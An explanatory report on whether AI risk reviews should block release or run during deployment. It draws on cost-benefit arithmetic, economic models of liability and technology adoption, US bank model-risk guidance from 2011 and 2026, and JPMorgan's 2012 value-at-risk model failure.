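# Whether AI risk governance should gate release or run alongside deployment

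## What it means to review AI before release or during use

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence check their systems for risks such as outputs too inaccurate for the job, unlawful treatment of customers, data leaks, and helping someone do harm. These checks take time, so someone has to decide whether people may use the system before they are finished. A release gate requires the review to end in approval before anyone uses or releases the system. Under concurrent review, people already use the system while the governance review proceeds.

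A bank must choose whether to review a model that scores loan applicants before release or during use, and a hospital faces the same choice with software that reads scans. The developer of a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time) can face it twice, because its staff may use a new model before the public does, or without any public release. This is called internal deployment, and a review required only before public launch does not cover it. Governments also face the choice, as the United States did with frontier models in 2026.

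A release gate keeps a flawed system away from people until someone has examined it, but it delays release, and reviewers see only what tests can show. Concurrent review makes the benefits available immediately and lets reviewers study real use, but a flaw keeps reaching users until someone notices it. Concurrent review therefore depends heavily on rollback, which means withdrawing a released version and restoring the previous one. Rollback works well for a chatbot that has started giving bad answers but does little for customer records that have already leaked.

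### Forms between the two

Much of the vocabulary for the middle ground between review before release and review during use comes from banking. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves generative AI outside its scope, but its terms carry over. Model risk is the chance of loss or harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Validation assesses whether a model performs as expected and what its limits are, and ongoing monitoring repeats such checks after the system goes live. Validation generally comes before first use, but if the business need is urgent, a bank may start using a model under interim limits, which restrict its use or require closer monitoring until the review is finished. For example, a lender might let a new model score only small loans until validation is complete.

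Reviews can also vary in strictness according to a model's materiality, which is how much depends on it. Materiality is judged by the model's exposure (the size of the portfolio it affects, for instance) and its purpose. *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model* (Mills, Bickford and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the Boston Consulting Group, sorts requests into four lanes by risk and novelty. An assistant that summarises internal meetings goes through self-service in hours. A customer-service chatbot that the company wants to extend to a new product line gets a check lasting days. An assistant that drafts credit memos for small-business loans gets a full review by a cross-functional team. The last lane is for uses that the company forbids. The proposal suggests that self-service could cover at least 75% of requests and the full review 5% to 15%. These figures are the consultancy's guesses,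 and nobody has measured them, but it is reasonable to worry that staff will give up on good ideas or use unreviewed AI if every request waits in the same queue.

Staged release means giving a system to a few users first and widening access as evidence comes in. *Building an Operating Model for AI Governance After Deployment* (Sabnis, 2026) describes a hypothetical but ordinary case. A company launches a model that chooses which offers customers see. Two weeks into the rollout, sales weaken in one customer segment and the support team hears complaints about irrelevant offers. The data scientists find that the model's inputs have shifted. The business owner pauses the rollout for that segment while the model keeps running for the others. The engineers adjust the inputs, and the company resumes the expansion once performance is back within agreed limits.

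### Who takes part

The developer builds and tests the system, knows the most about it, and usually wants it released. The business owner manages the operation that will use the system, answers for the results, and loses revenue while a review continues. The independent reviewer did not build the system and does not profit from it. Banks want this reviewer to provide effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve describes as critical analysis by experts with the skill, independence and standing to force changes. Standing is easy to overlook, but a reviewer who can write a critical memo and cannot hold up a launch is not running a gate. The regulator is the gatekeeper in some fields, while in others it only supervises a company's own review or steps in after harm.

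Concurrent review also requires that somebody have the authority to switch the system off. Sabnis points out that after launch, data science may own the model's performance, engineering its deployment and product its adoption, while no single leader has the authority to pause it. Sabnis recommends naming business, technical and governance owners before launch and agreeing which readings trigger an investigation, a restriction or a rollback. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures on how well this works, but its logic is hard to fault, because harm can continue while a team argues about who may withdraw a system.

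### What a gate saves and what it costs

A rough formula puts the two sides in the same unit. A gate pays when

p × d × H > T × B

where p is the chance that the system has a serious flaw, d the share of such flaws that the gate catches, H the harm a flaw would do before the organisation withdrew the system, T the delay in weeks and B the benefit the system brings each week. The left side is the harm the gate can expect to prevent. The right side is what the organisation gives up by waiting.

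For example, a system might have a one-in-ten chance of a serious flaw (p = 0.1), go through a gate that catches 60% of flaws (d = 0.6), and produce a weekly benefit of $100,000.

| Harm before withdrawal | Delay | The gate saves | The gate costs | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 8 weeks | $120,000 | $800,000 | No |
| $50 million | 8 weeks | $3 million | $800,000 | Yes |
| $2 million | 1 week | $120,000 | $100,000 | Yes |

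With an eight-week review, the break-even harm is about $13.3 million. On these numbers, the organisation does better to release the system and monitor it if the harm is below that amount, and to finish the review before release if the harm is above it.

The one-week result depends on the assumption that a fast review catches as much as a slow one. If rushing brings d below 0.5, the gate costs more than it saves. The $50 million result depends just as much on p, the chance of a serious flaw, which nobody knows well for a new system. If p is 2% instead of 10%, the gate saves $600,000, which is less than it costs.

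H also depends on how quickly someone notices the flaw. Suppose the $2 million is made up of $250,000 in harm a week for the eight weeks before anyone notices. Monitoring that finds the flaw in two weeks cuts H to $500,000 and the value of the gate to $30,000, which is less than even a one-week review costs. So spending on monitoring and rollback weakens the case for a gate, provided that the harm builds up slowly enough for someone to interrupt it.

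### Who pays for the harm

The sum also changes with whose harm goes into it. Suppose a flaw would do $50 million of harm but only $5 million of that would fall on the company. To the company an eight-week gate is worth $300,000 and costs $800,000, so it releases at once. Count everybody's losses and the gate would have left the world $2.2 million better off. (The benefit may also be wider than the company's own revenue, which pushes the other way.)

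Economists have studied a similar difference in timing for decades in their work on accident law. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares rules that constrain an activity directly with liability, which makes whoever caused an accident pay afterwards. Liability differs from concurrent review because a reviewer can stop an AI system long before a court hears of it. But Shavell's four considerations apply to both: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, how likely a lawsuit is, and what each approach costs to administer.

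The companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), expresses most of this mathematically. A party spends money on care, and more care makes an accident less likely. Ideally the party would weigh that spending against the full harm h, but under liability it weighs the spending against q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that someone sues and y is the value of the party's assets, because nobody can collect more than the party owns. A start-up with $5 million in assets and a 50% chance of being sued would choose its level of care as if a $50 million harm were only $2.5 million.

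A gate is a safety standard that parties must meet before they may act, so it does not depend on their wealth or on anyone suing. Its weakness is that the regulator in the model knows the spread of risks but not which party poses which, and so must set one standard fitted to the average. Safer parties then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. This is the familiar complaint about uniform AI review, and it supports scaling review to materiality where the reviewer can tell cases apart.

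Shavell found that the best policy is usually to use both safety standards and liability. When liability deters only partly, the regulator should set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the prospect of paying damages leads the riskier parties to exceed it. Liability adds nothing to the standard if injurers have almost nothing to lose, and the standard is unnecessary if they would certainly pay in full. For AI, this suggests a moderate gate before release backed by liability afterwards, with a stricter gate for developers who could never pay for the worst harm they might cause and for harms too scattered to trace.

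Administrative cost favours acting after harm occurs, up to a point. Shavell's later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2008), notes that liability costs nothing to run until then, whereas regulators generally incur costs more often. But liability cases are expensive, and estimates suggest a dollar or more of administrative cost for every dollar a victim receives.

### Waiting and learning

The discussion so far has assumed that the odds are fixed. In practice, people learn about a technology over time, and whether that is a reason to wait depends on how they learn.

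Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the economic case for going slowly. They model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the sectors that use it cannot switch back; their own example is secondary schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after finding that students learn less. Before any disaster, a sector should switch only when the extra output it gains each year exceeds

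μ × λ × η × L

where μ is the current belief that the technology is disastrous, λ the yearly rate at which a disaster would then show itself, η the chance of being unable to switch back, and L the long-run loss from switching and then meeting the disaster. Every quiet year lowers μ, so sectors should adopt one after another, those with the least to lose going first.

One example assumes a 20% initial chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years for it to appear, a 50% chance of being stuck with the technology, and damages of one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the 20% chance falls only to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology makes output grow at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it makes output grow at 3.8%. In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because damages grow with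 its capability, while a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

These decades should not be applied to a company's release schedule. In the illustration, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing, whereas the system in the worked example earns $100,000 in its first week. The role of irreversibility still applies, as does the point that firms adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage. One remedy that Acemoglu and Lensman propose amounts to applying materiality to a whole economy, by letting low-harm sectors choose freely and holding back high-harm ones until the risk looks small enough.

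In their model the passage of time alone reveals the danger, however few people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and sets against it learning by doing, where harm comes to light only through use. The difference can reverse the advice. Suppose a system yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, does damage of 5 in each if it is harmful, and has a 30% chance of being harmful. A regulator looking at one period expects 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and refuses. But if full use in the first period reveals the truth, the regulator can withdraw a harmful system and keep a harmless one. The second period is then worth 0.7 × 1, or 0.63 after a 10% discount, and the trial comes out ahead by 0.13. If nobody can withdraw the system, the second period repeats the expected loss and the total falls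 to −0.95. (The January 2024 manuscript prints too generous a threshold for when a trial is worthwhile, because of a sign slip in the last step. Its own payoffs put the limit here at a 32% chance of harm.)

Gans sorts the results by how people learn and whether they can reverse adoption. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt even if they could learn nothing more, and a pessimist is one who would not.

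| How people learn about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimist slows down; pessimist may speed up |
| In the lab | No change | Optimist slows down; pessimist does not change |

The two papers therefore disagree less than they first appear to. In both, an optimist should slow adoption down if nobody can reverse it. They disagree about whether anyone can find the harm without exposing people to it, though Acemoglu and Lensman concede in their closing remarks that early adoption may help society learn, which could justify trials in a few sectors. For Gans, the answer varies by field. Testing before sale works for drugs, buildings and physical products because they behave in use much as they did in the test. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response, as students do with chatbots and users with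 a new social media algorithm.

In this model, partial adoption, as in a staged release, makes sense only when adoption is irreversible. Otherwise, the best choice is to release to everyone or no one. This result follows from assuming that the chance of noticing harm equals the share of users who adopt the system, so a release to 5% of users has a 5% chance of exposing a harmful system. That understates the chance for software with millions of users. A release to 5% of them is enough to reveal a flaw that affects one user in a thousand, without exposing the other 95% to it.

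### What the formula leaves out

Some flaws appear only in use. The formula includes them in the 40% that the gate misses but does not separate them out, although they can be the larger part of the problem. In the $50 million case, the gate prevents $3 million of expected harm and lets through another $2 million (0.1 × 0.4 × $50 million), which is more than the cost of the delay. An organisation that stops reviewing a system once the gate approves it still faces that remaining risk, which only ongoing monitoring can reduce.

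The formula also leaves out the value of learning from use. It counts only the benefit lost during each week of delay, but if a flaw appears only among real users, waiting eight weeks also delays its discovery by eight weeks. This objection is weak if reviewers can use those weeks to run tests that would expose the flaw. A delay without testing is hard to defend, whether one expects to learn from tests before release or from use.

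Some harms cannot be measured in money, such as a patient's death or an election that people no longer trust. An analyst can still assign them dollar figures and multiply, and the result will look as exact as the rest of the table. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in units of output and treat one unit of damage as offsetting one unit of consumption, but they acknowledge that this exchange rate may not hold for existential risk. Someone reviewing a system that could kill patients may reasonably decide first which tests it must pass, whatever the delay costs, and then use the formula only to choose the cheapest way to run them.

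## How US banks review models before and after first use

American banks have had something close to a release gate for their statistical models since at least 2011. That year, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve wrote *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Fed's number for it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a third supervisor, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with revised guidance, the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, which is little more than half as long.

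The two texts differ on when a review must finish, but they describe nearly the same process from a model's first draft to its retirement. A bank with $100 billion in assets might want a new model to score applications for personal loans.

### From draft to approval

The developers first write down the model's purpose, which is to estimate each applicant's chance of defaulting within two years. The bank will refuse anyone above 8%. The developers then enter the model in the model inventory, a register of every model that the bank is building, is using or has recently retired. The entry covers the model's inputs and outputs, the people responsible for it, any restrictions on its use, the dates of past and planned validations, and any exceptions to policy. If the bank runs the model before validation is complete, an auditor should find that listed among the exceptions.

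The bank next rates the model's materiality. It will use this model to decide who can borrow in a $4 billion loan book, so the model's exposure and purpose both put it in the top tier, which bankers call Tier 1. A model that forecasts how many cashiers a branch needs on Fridays would rank at the bottom. Under the 2026 text, the bank doesn't have to do much more with the cashier model than keep it on a list and watch for changes that would make it material. The Federal Reserve also considers a model's inherent risk, which comes from its complexity, assumptions and data. This is separate from materiality, so a simple model can still be highly material.

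The developers test the model before they hand it over. They fit it to past loans, check its predictions on loans they held back, and then try it on loans from a later year. They give it extreme inputs to find where it fails. They also look at other models that use its output, such as the one that estimates how much money to set aside for losses. A credit score has to rank borrowers correctly and estimate their level of risk accurately. The test of ranking is how often the model rates a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who repaid, and random guessing would get this right 50% of the time. A model that estimated every borrower's risk at half its true level would rank borrowers perfectly but still lead the bank to lend to people it should refuse.

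Independent validators then take over, starting with the model's conceptual soundness: whether the design makes sense, whether the data represent the people who will apply, and whether the developers have evidence for their choices. Suppose the developers trained the model on customers who walked into branches, but the bank plans to use it in a phone app. Good test scores on branch customers would not show whether the model works for app users, and a validator could spot the problem just by reading the documentation.

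The validators also carry out outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened. In back-testing, one form of this, they use a period that the developers did not draw on. If the model predicts an average default rate r across n loans, the number of defaults should fall within

n × r ± 1.96 × √(n × r × (1 − r))

about 95% of the time. For 10,000 loans and a predicted rate of 3%, that means 267 to 333 defaults. If the bank's records show 360, the validators have to find out why. The formula assumes that borrowers default independently of one another. In a recession they don't, so 360 could mean a flawed model or just a bad year.

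Part of a credit model's review has to take place while the bank is using it, however long validators have before launch. The model predicts default over two years, so a full test of its live predictions takes two years. In 2011 the OCC called for keeping the long back-test and adding early-warning measures that start very soon after launch. Missed first payments would be one such measure. The bank also knows only how accepted applicants behaved, not whether those it refused would have repaid. If the new model would accept some of the people previously refused, there is very little evidence behind its predictions for them.

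Approval can come with conditions. If the validators find significant deficiencies, the 2011 text calls for the bank to forbid use of the model, or allow it only under "very tight constraints", until the developers fix the problems. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. Here the validators might approve the model for salaried applicants but not for self-employed ones, for whom there is little data.

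### After launch

Monitoring starts when the model goes live. Staff check that the data feeds are still accurate, that nobody has altered the code without permission, and that applicants still resemble the people in the training data. They compare the model's scores with a benchmark, such as a credit bureau's scores. They also track overrides, in which a loan officer sets the model's answer aside. Suppose officers approve 500 applicants whom the model rated at a 12% chance of default, and only 20, or 4%, default. The officers are evidently using information that the model lacks, and the developers should look for it.

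SR 11-7 also called on banks to review every model at least once a year, to decide whether it still worked and whether the existing validation was enough. This review is lighter than a validation, and people have confused the two. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, cites a 2025 notice in which the agency clarified that community banks did not need to validate their models annually.

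After a material change to a model, validators review it again before the new version goes live. For example, developers might add data on applicants' rent payments a year after launch. The bank can score the same applications with the old and new versions and compare both sets of scores with what the borrowers later do. The OCC calls this parallel outcomes analysis. If the new version does no better, it needs more work before it replaces the old one.

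A bank can quickly roll back to its old scorecard, but this corrects only future decisions. The loans that the bad model approved stay on the books for years, and the customers it wrongly refused have gone elsewhere.

### Developers, validators and auditors

A business unit owns the model and is responsible for its use. Developers build it, and validators work in a separate control function. Internal audit checks that this arrangement works by looking at whether validators finish on time, whether the inventory is complete, and whether anyone enforces the limits on use. Auditors do not repeat the validation. Under the 2011 guidance, an auditor who has done some validation work should not help assess the overall framework, because they would be evaluating their own work.

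According to the same text, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have better incentives when they are separate from development and when their pay depends on the quality of their reviews. Competence means the technical skill to criticise the model and enough knowledge of the business to see how people will use it. Influence is harder to observe, but the OCC suggested a good test: a record of cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use, because of a validation. A long run of approvals without any changes could mean that the validators lack influence or that the developers are exceptionally good.

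The agencies also explained why user complaints cannot replace validation. Users rarely challenge a result that favours them. A lending manager whose bonus depends on volume will object when the model rejects good customers but has little reason to object when it approves bad ones. Any review during deployment that relies on users to report problems has this weakness.

Banks do not always keep the roles apart. Deloitte's *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025) surveyed 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa. Only 48% of them separate the model's owner from its developer. After launch, the owner does the monitoring at 30% of the banks and the developer at another 30%, so the people watching for trouble are often the ones it would embarrass. American banks seem to do better on formal independence, at least for the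 reviewers themselves. In the annual survey by the industry association ProSight (2026), 89% of respondents said that their model risk team reports to an independent control group. (ProSight's summary gives no sample size.)

### Inventories, staff and weeks

Large banks have many models to review. In Deloitte's survey, small banks (under €30 billion in assets) average 58 models, medium ones 132 and large ones (over €100 billion) 365. These averages exclude the biggest outliers, including six large banks with more than 1,000 models each, one of which has 3,774. RMA (2024), a Risk Management Association survey of 100 senior risk leaders at mostly North American banks, found a mean of 175. Risk.net's *Model Risk* (2026), a study of 44 banks, found a range from 25–74 models at some banks to 2,500–4,999 at one of America's largest. These counts are hard to compare because one bank may list a whole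 credit-rating system as a single model where another lists each component.

Banks have fewer reviewers than models. Banks with more than $250 billion in assets have an average of 115 people on validation and say they need 18 more, according to RMA. At 93% of the small banks in Deloitte's survey, the validation team has at most ten people. An earlier RMA survey of 53 institutions found a median of two developers for every validator.

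McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that the number of validations rose by more than 10% in a year at the banks it surveyed in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It adds that automation can cut validation time by 30% to 50%. But in Deloitte's survey, 26% of banks said automation had significantly improved the efficiency of their validation, and 36% said it had made no difference.

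Figures on how long a validation takes are hard to find. The best come from McKinsey's *Model risk management 2.0 evolves to address continued uncertainty of risk-related events*, an undated article from the recovery after the COVID-19 pandemic that gives no sample size. It reports these averages, in weeks:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first validation | 12 | 6 | 4 |
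| United States, periodic validation | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Europe, first validation | 20 | 13 | 9 |
| Europe, periodic validation | 11 | 6 | 4 |

With the odds and weekly benefit from the earlier worked example, a 12-week gate is worthwhile only if a flaw would do more than $20 million of harm. For a four-week gate, the threshold is about $6.7 million. So it makes sense that banks give the longest reviews to the models that could do the most damage. The actual delay can be shorter than the weeks in the table if validators start before developers finish, or longer if a model waits in a queue first.

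After launch, banks usually repeat full validations less often than annual reviews. Among RMA's respondents, a quarter validate their riskiest models annually, half every two years, and a quarter less often. Almost 90% of respondents said an annual review had found problems, and 68% said these reviews sometimes lead directly to a new validation.

Only 40% of banks in ProSight's survey said they would pause a model after a sufficiently severe finding until the problem was fixed. Leaving the model running can be reasonable, since a bank that switches off its credit-scoring model still has to decide on applications. But this is a reason to have a fallback ready, and according to Risk.net's *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, many banks have no documented plan for the failure of a Tier 1 model. The same study of 44 banks found that even some large lenders validate models well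 before deployment but improvise when breaches occur afterwards.

The gate is also weaker for models that a bank buys. In ProSight's survey, 2% of respondents said vendors explain the hidden parts of their models very well or extremely well, but 96% had not ended any vendor relationship over model risk failings in three years. A review that almost never leads a bank to reject a product can still improve how the bank uses it, by adding limits or closer monitoring, but it puts little pressure on the vendor.

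### What changed in April 2026

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Validation before first use, in proportion to risk; temporary exceptions with controls such as deadlines and limits on use | Validation "generally" before first use; earlier use possible for reasons such as an urgent business need, with users informed and controls in place |
| Serious flaws | No use, or very tight constraints, until fixed; rejection if beyond repair | Corrective action where warranted, such as adjustment or redevelopment |
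| Frequency | Review at least annually; full validation at a fixed interval as good practice | No set interval |
| Banks | All sizes, in proportion | Mainly those above $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Almost any quantitative method that produces estimates | Complex methods only; no simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Force | Guidance in the language of supervisory expectations | Explicitly unenforceable |

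The Federal Reserve's 2011 cover letter applied the old guidance to every banking organisation it supervised, with allowance for size and complexity. Under the revised guidance, a bank with less than $30 billion in assets can generally leave the guidance aside unless its models are unusually numerous or complex, or its business goes beyond ordinary community banking. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the OCC uses the same $30 billion threshold to define a community bank.

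The definition of a model has also narrowed. It now excludes simple calculations like those in spreadsheets, although the 2011 text described spreadsheets as "particularly prone to model risk" and they contributed to JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss. A complex model that runs in a spreadsheet should still count. A machine-learning credit score also remains in scope, since the only AI the new text excludes is generative AI and AI agents, as the OCC (2026) later confirmed to its examiners.

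Along with SR 11-7, the OCC's April bulletin withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models and the model risk booklet in its handbook for examiners. Examiners now work from a short statement of principles instead of a manual.

Like the new guidance, SR 11-7 was formally non-binding, but it tied its advice to "supervisory expectations", and a bank that ignored it could not be sure what an examiner would do. The agencies now promise that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. Under a footnote, they may still act over violations of law, or over unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. This wording fits the footnote better, because a bank in trouble over an unsafe practice will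 probably have departed from the guidance as well.

### Does the new text weaken the gate?

SR 11-7 already let a bank use a model early if scarce data or "other limitations" prevented the bank from completing the necessary validation first. The bank then had to document the gap, tell users and senior managers, and compensate with other controls. Control staff could also grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation procedures, so even the old regime did not strictly require full validation before first use.

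A bank can also have good reason to use a model before it has been validated. Suppose a recession has begun, and the bank's old scorecard predicts that 3% of borrowers will default, but 6% now do. A replacement is ready but has not been validated. If validation takes twelve weeks, the bank will spend that time lending on a model it knows is wrong. The usual argument for a gate assumes that waiting does no harm, which is not true in this case.

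The OCC's 2011 text specified that control staff, rather than the business unit, could grant an exception, and it suggested deadlines for finishing the validation. SR 26-2 doesn't specify who can grant one or mention a deadline. It also gives a commercial reason, urgent business need, as its example of a justification. Business units usually consider their own launches urgent, and without a deadline an interim arrangement can last for years.

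The case for early use then depends largely on whether interim limits keep the model away from decisions where a mistake would be expensive. Suppose a new model would save the bank $50,000 a week during a 12-week validation, with a one-in-ten chance of a flaw that would cost $8 million over that time. Early use would save $600,000 against an expected loss of $800,000, so the bank should wait. Limiting the model to a random fifth of applications would reduce the savings to $120,000 and the expected loss to $160,000, so waiting would still be better, though the bank might accept the smaller net loss for what it would learn. But if loans under $5,000 provide 60% of the savings and only 15% of the possible loss, restricting the model to them would save $360,000 against an expected loss of $120,000, making early use worthwhile.

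Safety margins need similar care. The bank could raise every predicted default rate by a fifth until validation is complete. That would protect it if the model slightly underestimated every applicant's risk, but would do little if the model ranked applicants wrongly. The 2011 text warned banks that an adjustment that looks conservative may not be. The new text omits this warning.

The looser rules on review frequency are easier to defend. Before the new guidance, about 30% of the institutions in ProSight's survey did not validate their lowest-risk models. Banks in Risk.net's study complained that such models get too many reviews. If a team of 115 is 18 people short, reviewing the cashier forecast takes time it could use to review the credit score. For these low-risk models, the 2026 text mostly records a sensible practice that banks already followed.

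Banks may not spend the saved time on riskier models. KPMG, which advises banks on compliance, recommends concentrating expert validators on the highest-risk models, but it also says that the narrower definition allows "aggressive inventory de-scoping". A bank could remove models from its inventory and then cut its validation team, which would reduce the number of reviews without improving those that remain.

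The loss of force is more serious, although neither text was ever binding. Under SR 11-7, a validator who wanted to delay a launch could warn the business unit that examiners would object. SR 26-2 removes most of that threat, because an examiner who wants to act must now point to a broken law or an unsafe practice, which is easier to do after a loss than before one. The validator's influence therefore depends on the bank's own management, and it is weakest where managers most want to launch.

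Some of the lost pressure could come from inside the bank. In ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, the model risk expert Kevin Oden argues that banks keep the familiar structure of development, validation and governance but take on more of the burden of explaining and defending their choices. Someone still has to ask for those explanations, and relying on auditors to do so carries a risk. A month before SR 26-2 came out, Xiao (2026) reported in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* that risk managers warned the United States was replacing supervisors with auditors, which could compromise the auditors' independence. SR 26-2 does not strengthen the auditors' position, since it describes their role only where internal audit is part of a bank's model risk management.

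The old regime, SR 11-7, also had limits. RMA cites Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023 while the guidance was in force. The Federal Reserve concluded that the bank had failed to assess and manage its interest-rate risk as rates rose sharply. Banks typically measure this risk with models. An annual review does not help much if nobody acts on the models' results or if the models lag behind events.

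On balance, the new text weakens the gate moderately for high-risk models and hardly at all for trivial ones. The missing deadline and the promise of no criticism matter more than the wording on timing. This is a judgement about incentives, because the surveys so far mostly describe practice under the old guidance. They also don't report how many models banks run before validation is complete, how long those exceptions stay open, or how many of the models later fail. Banks should be able to get the first two figures from their own inventories if they still record policy exceptions there.

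## JPMorgan's 2012 value-at-risk model

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model for measuring how much one of its units could lose in a day. The bank's reviewers had approved it, and SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, had been in force for nine months. The model halved the unit's reported risk, the unit kept increasing its bets, and by the end of the year it had lost at least $6.2 billion. The model was statistical and used no machine learning, but it went through the kind of independent review that banks now apply to AI models.

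Value at risk (VaR) estimates the most a portfolio should lose over a given period, at a given confidence level. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $95 million at 95% confidence, it should lose more than that on only about one trading day in twenty.

Two investigations reconstructed what happened. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) combines a bipartisan staff report with a large collection of the bank's internal emails. The bank's management task force had published its report two months earlier. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, questioned the task force's independence because the task force described its views on the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". This is a good reason to treat its findings on senior management with care, but it matters less for the model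 review, where the bank was admitting its own mistakes.

### Why the bank changed the model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of customers' deposits that the bank had not lent out. A few of its traders in London also ran a portfolio of credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a borrower's default. The bank intended this portfolio to offset some of its losses if borrowers failed to repay.

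In December 2011, senior management told the office to shrink the portfolio. The traders also had to keep trading costs down and preserve the chance to profit from unexpected bankruptcies. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014) describes how the traders tried to do all of this by buying more protection against defaults by risky companies and selling protection on safer ones to cover part of the cost. The portfolio instead tripled, from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012.

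The growth soon pushed the office over its own VaR limit of $95 million for four consecutive days in January. This also put the whole bank over its limit of $125 million, which Dimon and the chief risk officer agreed to raise to $140 million until the end of the month. Under the bank's rules, a unit over its limit had to cut its exposure immediately unless everyone responsible for the limit approved an exception. But the office was waiting for approval of a new VaR model, which would lower its VaR without any change to its positions.

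The bank legitimately needed a new model to comply with upcoming international capital rules. The traders also believed that the old model overstated their risk. Patrick Hagan, a quantitative analyst in the investment office, built the replacement. According to the task force, he had never built a VaR model before and did not get the support he asked for.

Emails published by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations show what the office wanted from the review. One, from January, advised colleagues to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation and QR" (QR was the bank's quantitative research group). Another estimated that the office's VaR for 26 January would be about $76 million under the new model, against more than $115 million under the old one. The sender expected final approval on Monday, after which "limit issues should therefore cease".

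The new model was approved on Monday, 30 January, and the bank applied it to its figures from the previous Friday. The office's reported VaR for that Friday fell from $132 million to $66 million.

### What the reviewers tested and what they left open

The bank's Model Review Group did only limited back-testing, which for a VaR model means counting how often actual losses exceed the estimate. The investment office said it lacked the historical position data for a longer test, and the reviewers accepted this. They also did not compare the new model's results with the old one's, because they reasoned that the new model was more sophisticated and so should be more accurate.

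Failing to compare the new model's results with the old model's was probably JPMorgan's worst mistake. The comparison would have taken almost no effort, because the old model was still running and staff were already emailing each other both sets of figures. A new model can be right even if it halves reported risk, but a reviewer who saw the two figures side by side would have wanted to know which positions accounted for the difference and whether recent losses fitted the higher or the lower estimate.

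The comparison would also have shown that the new model in effect loosened the limit. If VaR rises in proportion to the size of the positions, an office with a VaR of $132 million has to cut them by 28% to get under $95 million. If the new model puts the VaR of the same positions at $66 million, the office can instead increase them by 44% before reaching the limit. To keep the restriction as tight as before, the bank would have had to lower the limit to $47.5 million when it changed the model.

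The reviewers did notice one serious problem. Staff were calculating VaR by hand, copying and pasting data between spreadsheets, a process the review group called "error prone", according to the trade magazine CFO. The group approved the model anyway, with an action plan under which the office would automate the calculation at the time of approval. The task force found that the group had no basis for thinking the office could meet that timetable. The office never automated the calculation, and neither the reviewers nor the office's own risk staff checked whether it had.

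The task force also found some evidence that pressure from the investment office led the group to speed up its review and may have made it more willing to overlook operational flaws. Some risk managers inside the office did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices, and its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions.

### Dividing by the wrong number

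The most famous error was in a single formula. The Baseline Scenario's *The Importance of Excel* (2013), a blog post by James Kwak, drew attention to it in the task force's appendix. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet was supposed to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide by their average:

change = (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

It divided by their sum instead:

change = (new − old) / (new + old)

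Suppose a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. The correct formula divides the change by the average of the two rates, which gives 9.5%. The spreadsheet divided by their sum, which is always twice the average, so it recorded this change as 4.8% and every other movement at half its true size. Halving the measured volatility makes the model's risk estimate much lower.

The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered VaR, but it could not tell by how much, or whether the error affected every instrument. Although VaR also halved, from $132 million to $66 million, part of that fall could have come from the new method itself, which the traders had expected to produce lower figures even when it worked properly.

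The task force also could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet. Staff often changed the formulas and code, with few controls. A careful reviewer could have found the error before approval if it was there in January, but no review before release, however long, could have caught an error introduced in February.

The bank found the error only after the losses led it to re-examine the model. On 10 May, Dimon told investors that the new model had been inadequate, and the bank went back to the old one after just over three months. In April, the bank had reported a first-quarter average VaR of $67 million for the office. Under the old model, the figure was $129 million.

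### How much of the loss the model caused

The bank lost money because, when the market moved, the protection its traders owned lost value faster than the protection they had sold. A perfect VaR model would not have changed those prices. The strategy was also approved before the model. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale E* (Zeissler and Metrick, 2019), the strategy was approved on 26 January, four days before reviewers approved the model. The portfolio had been losing money since the start of that month.

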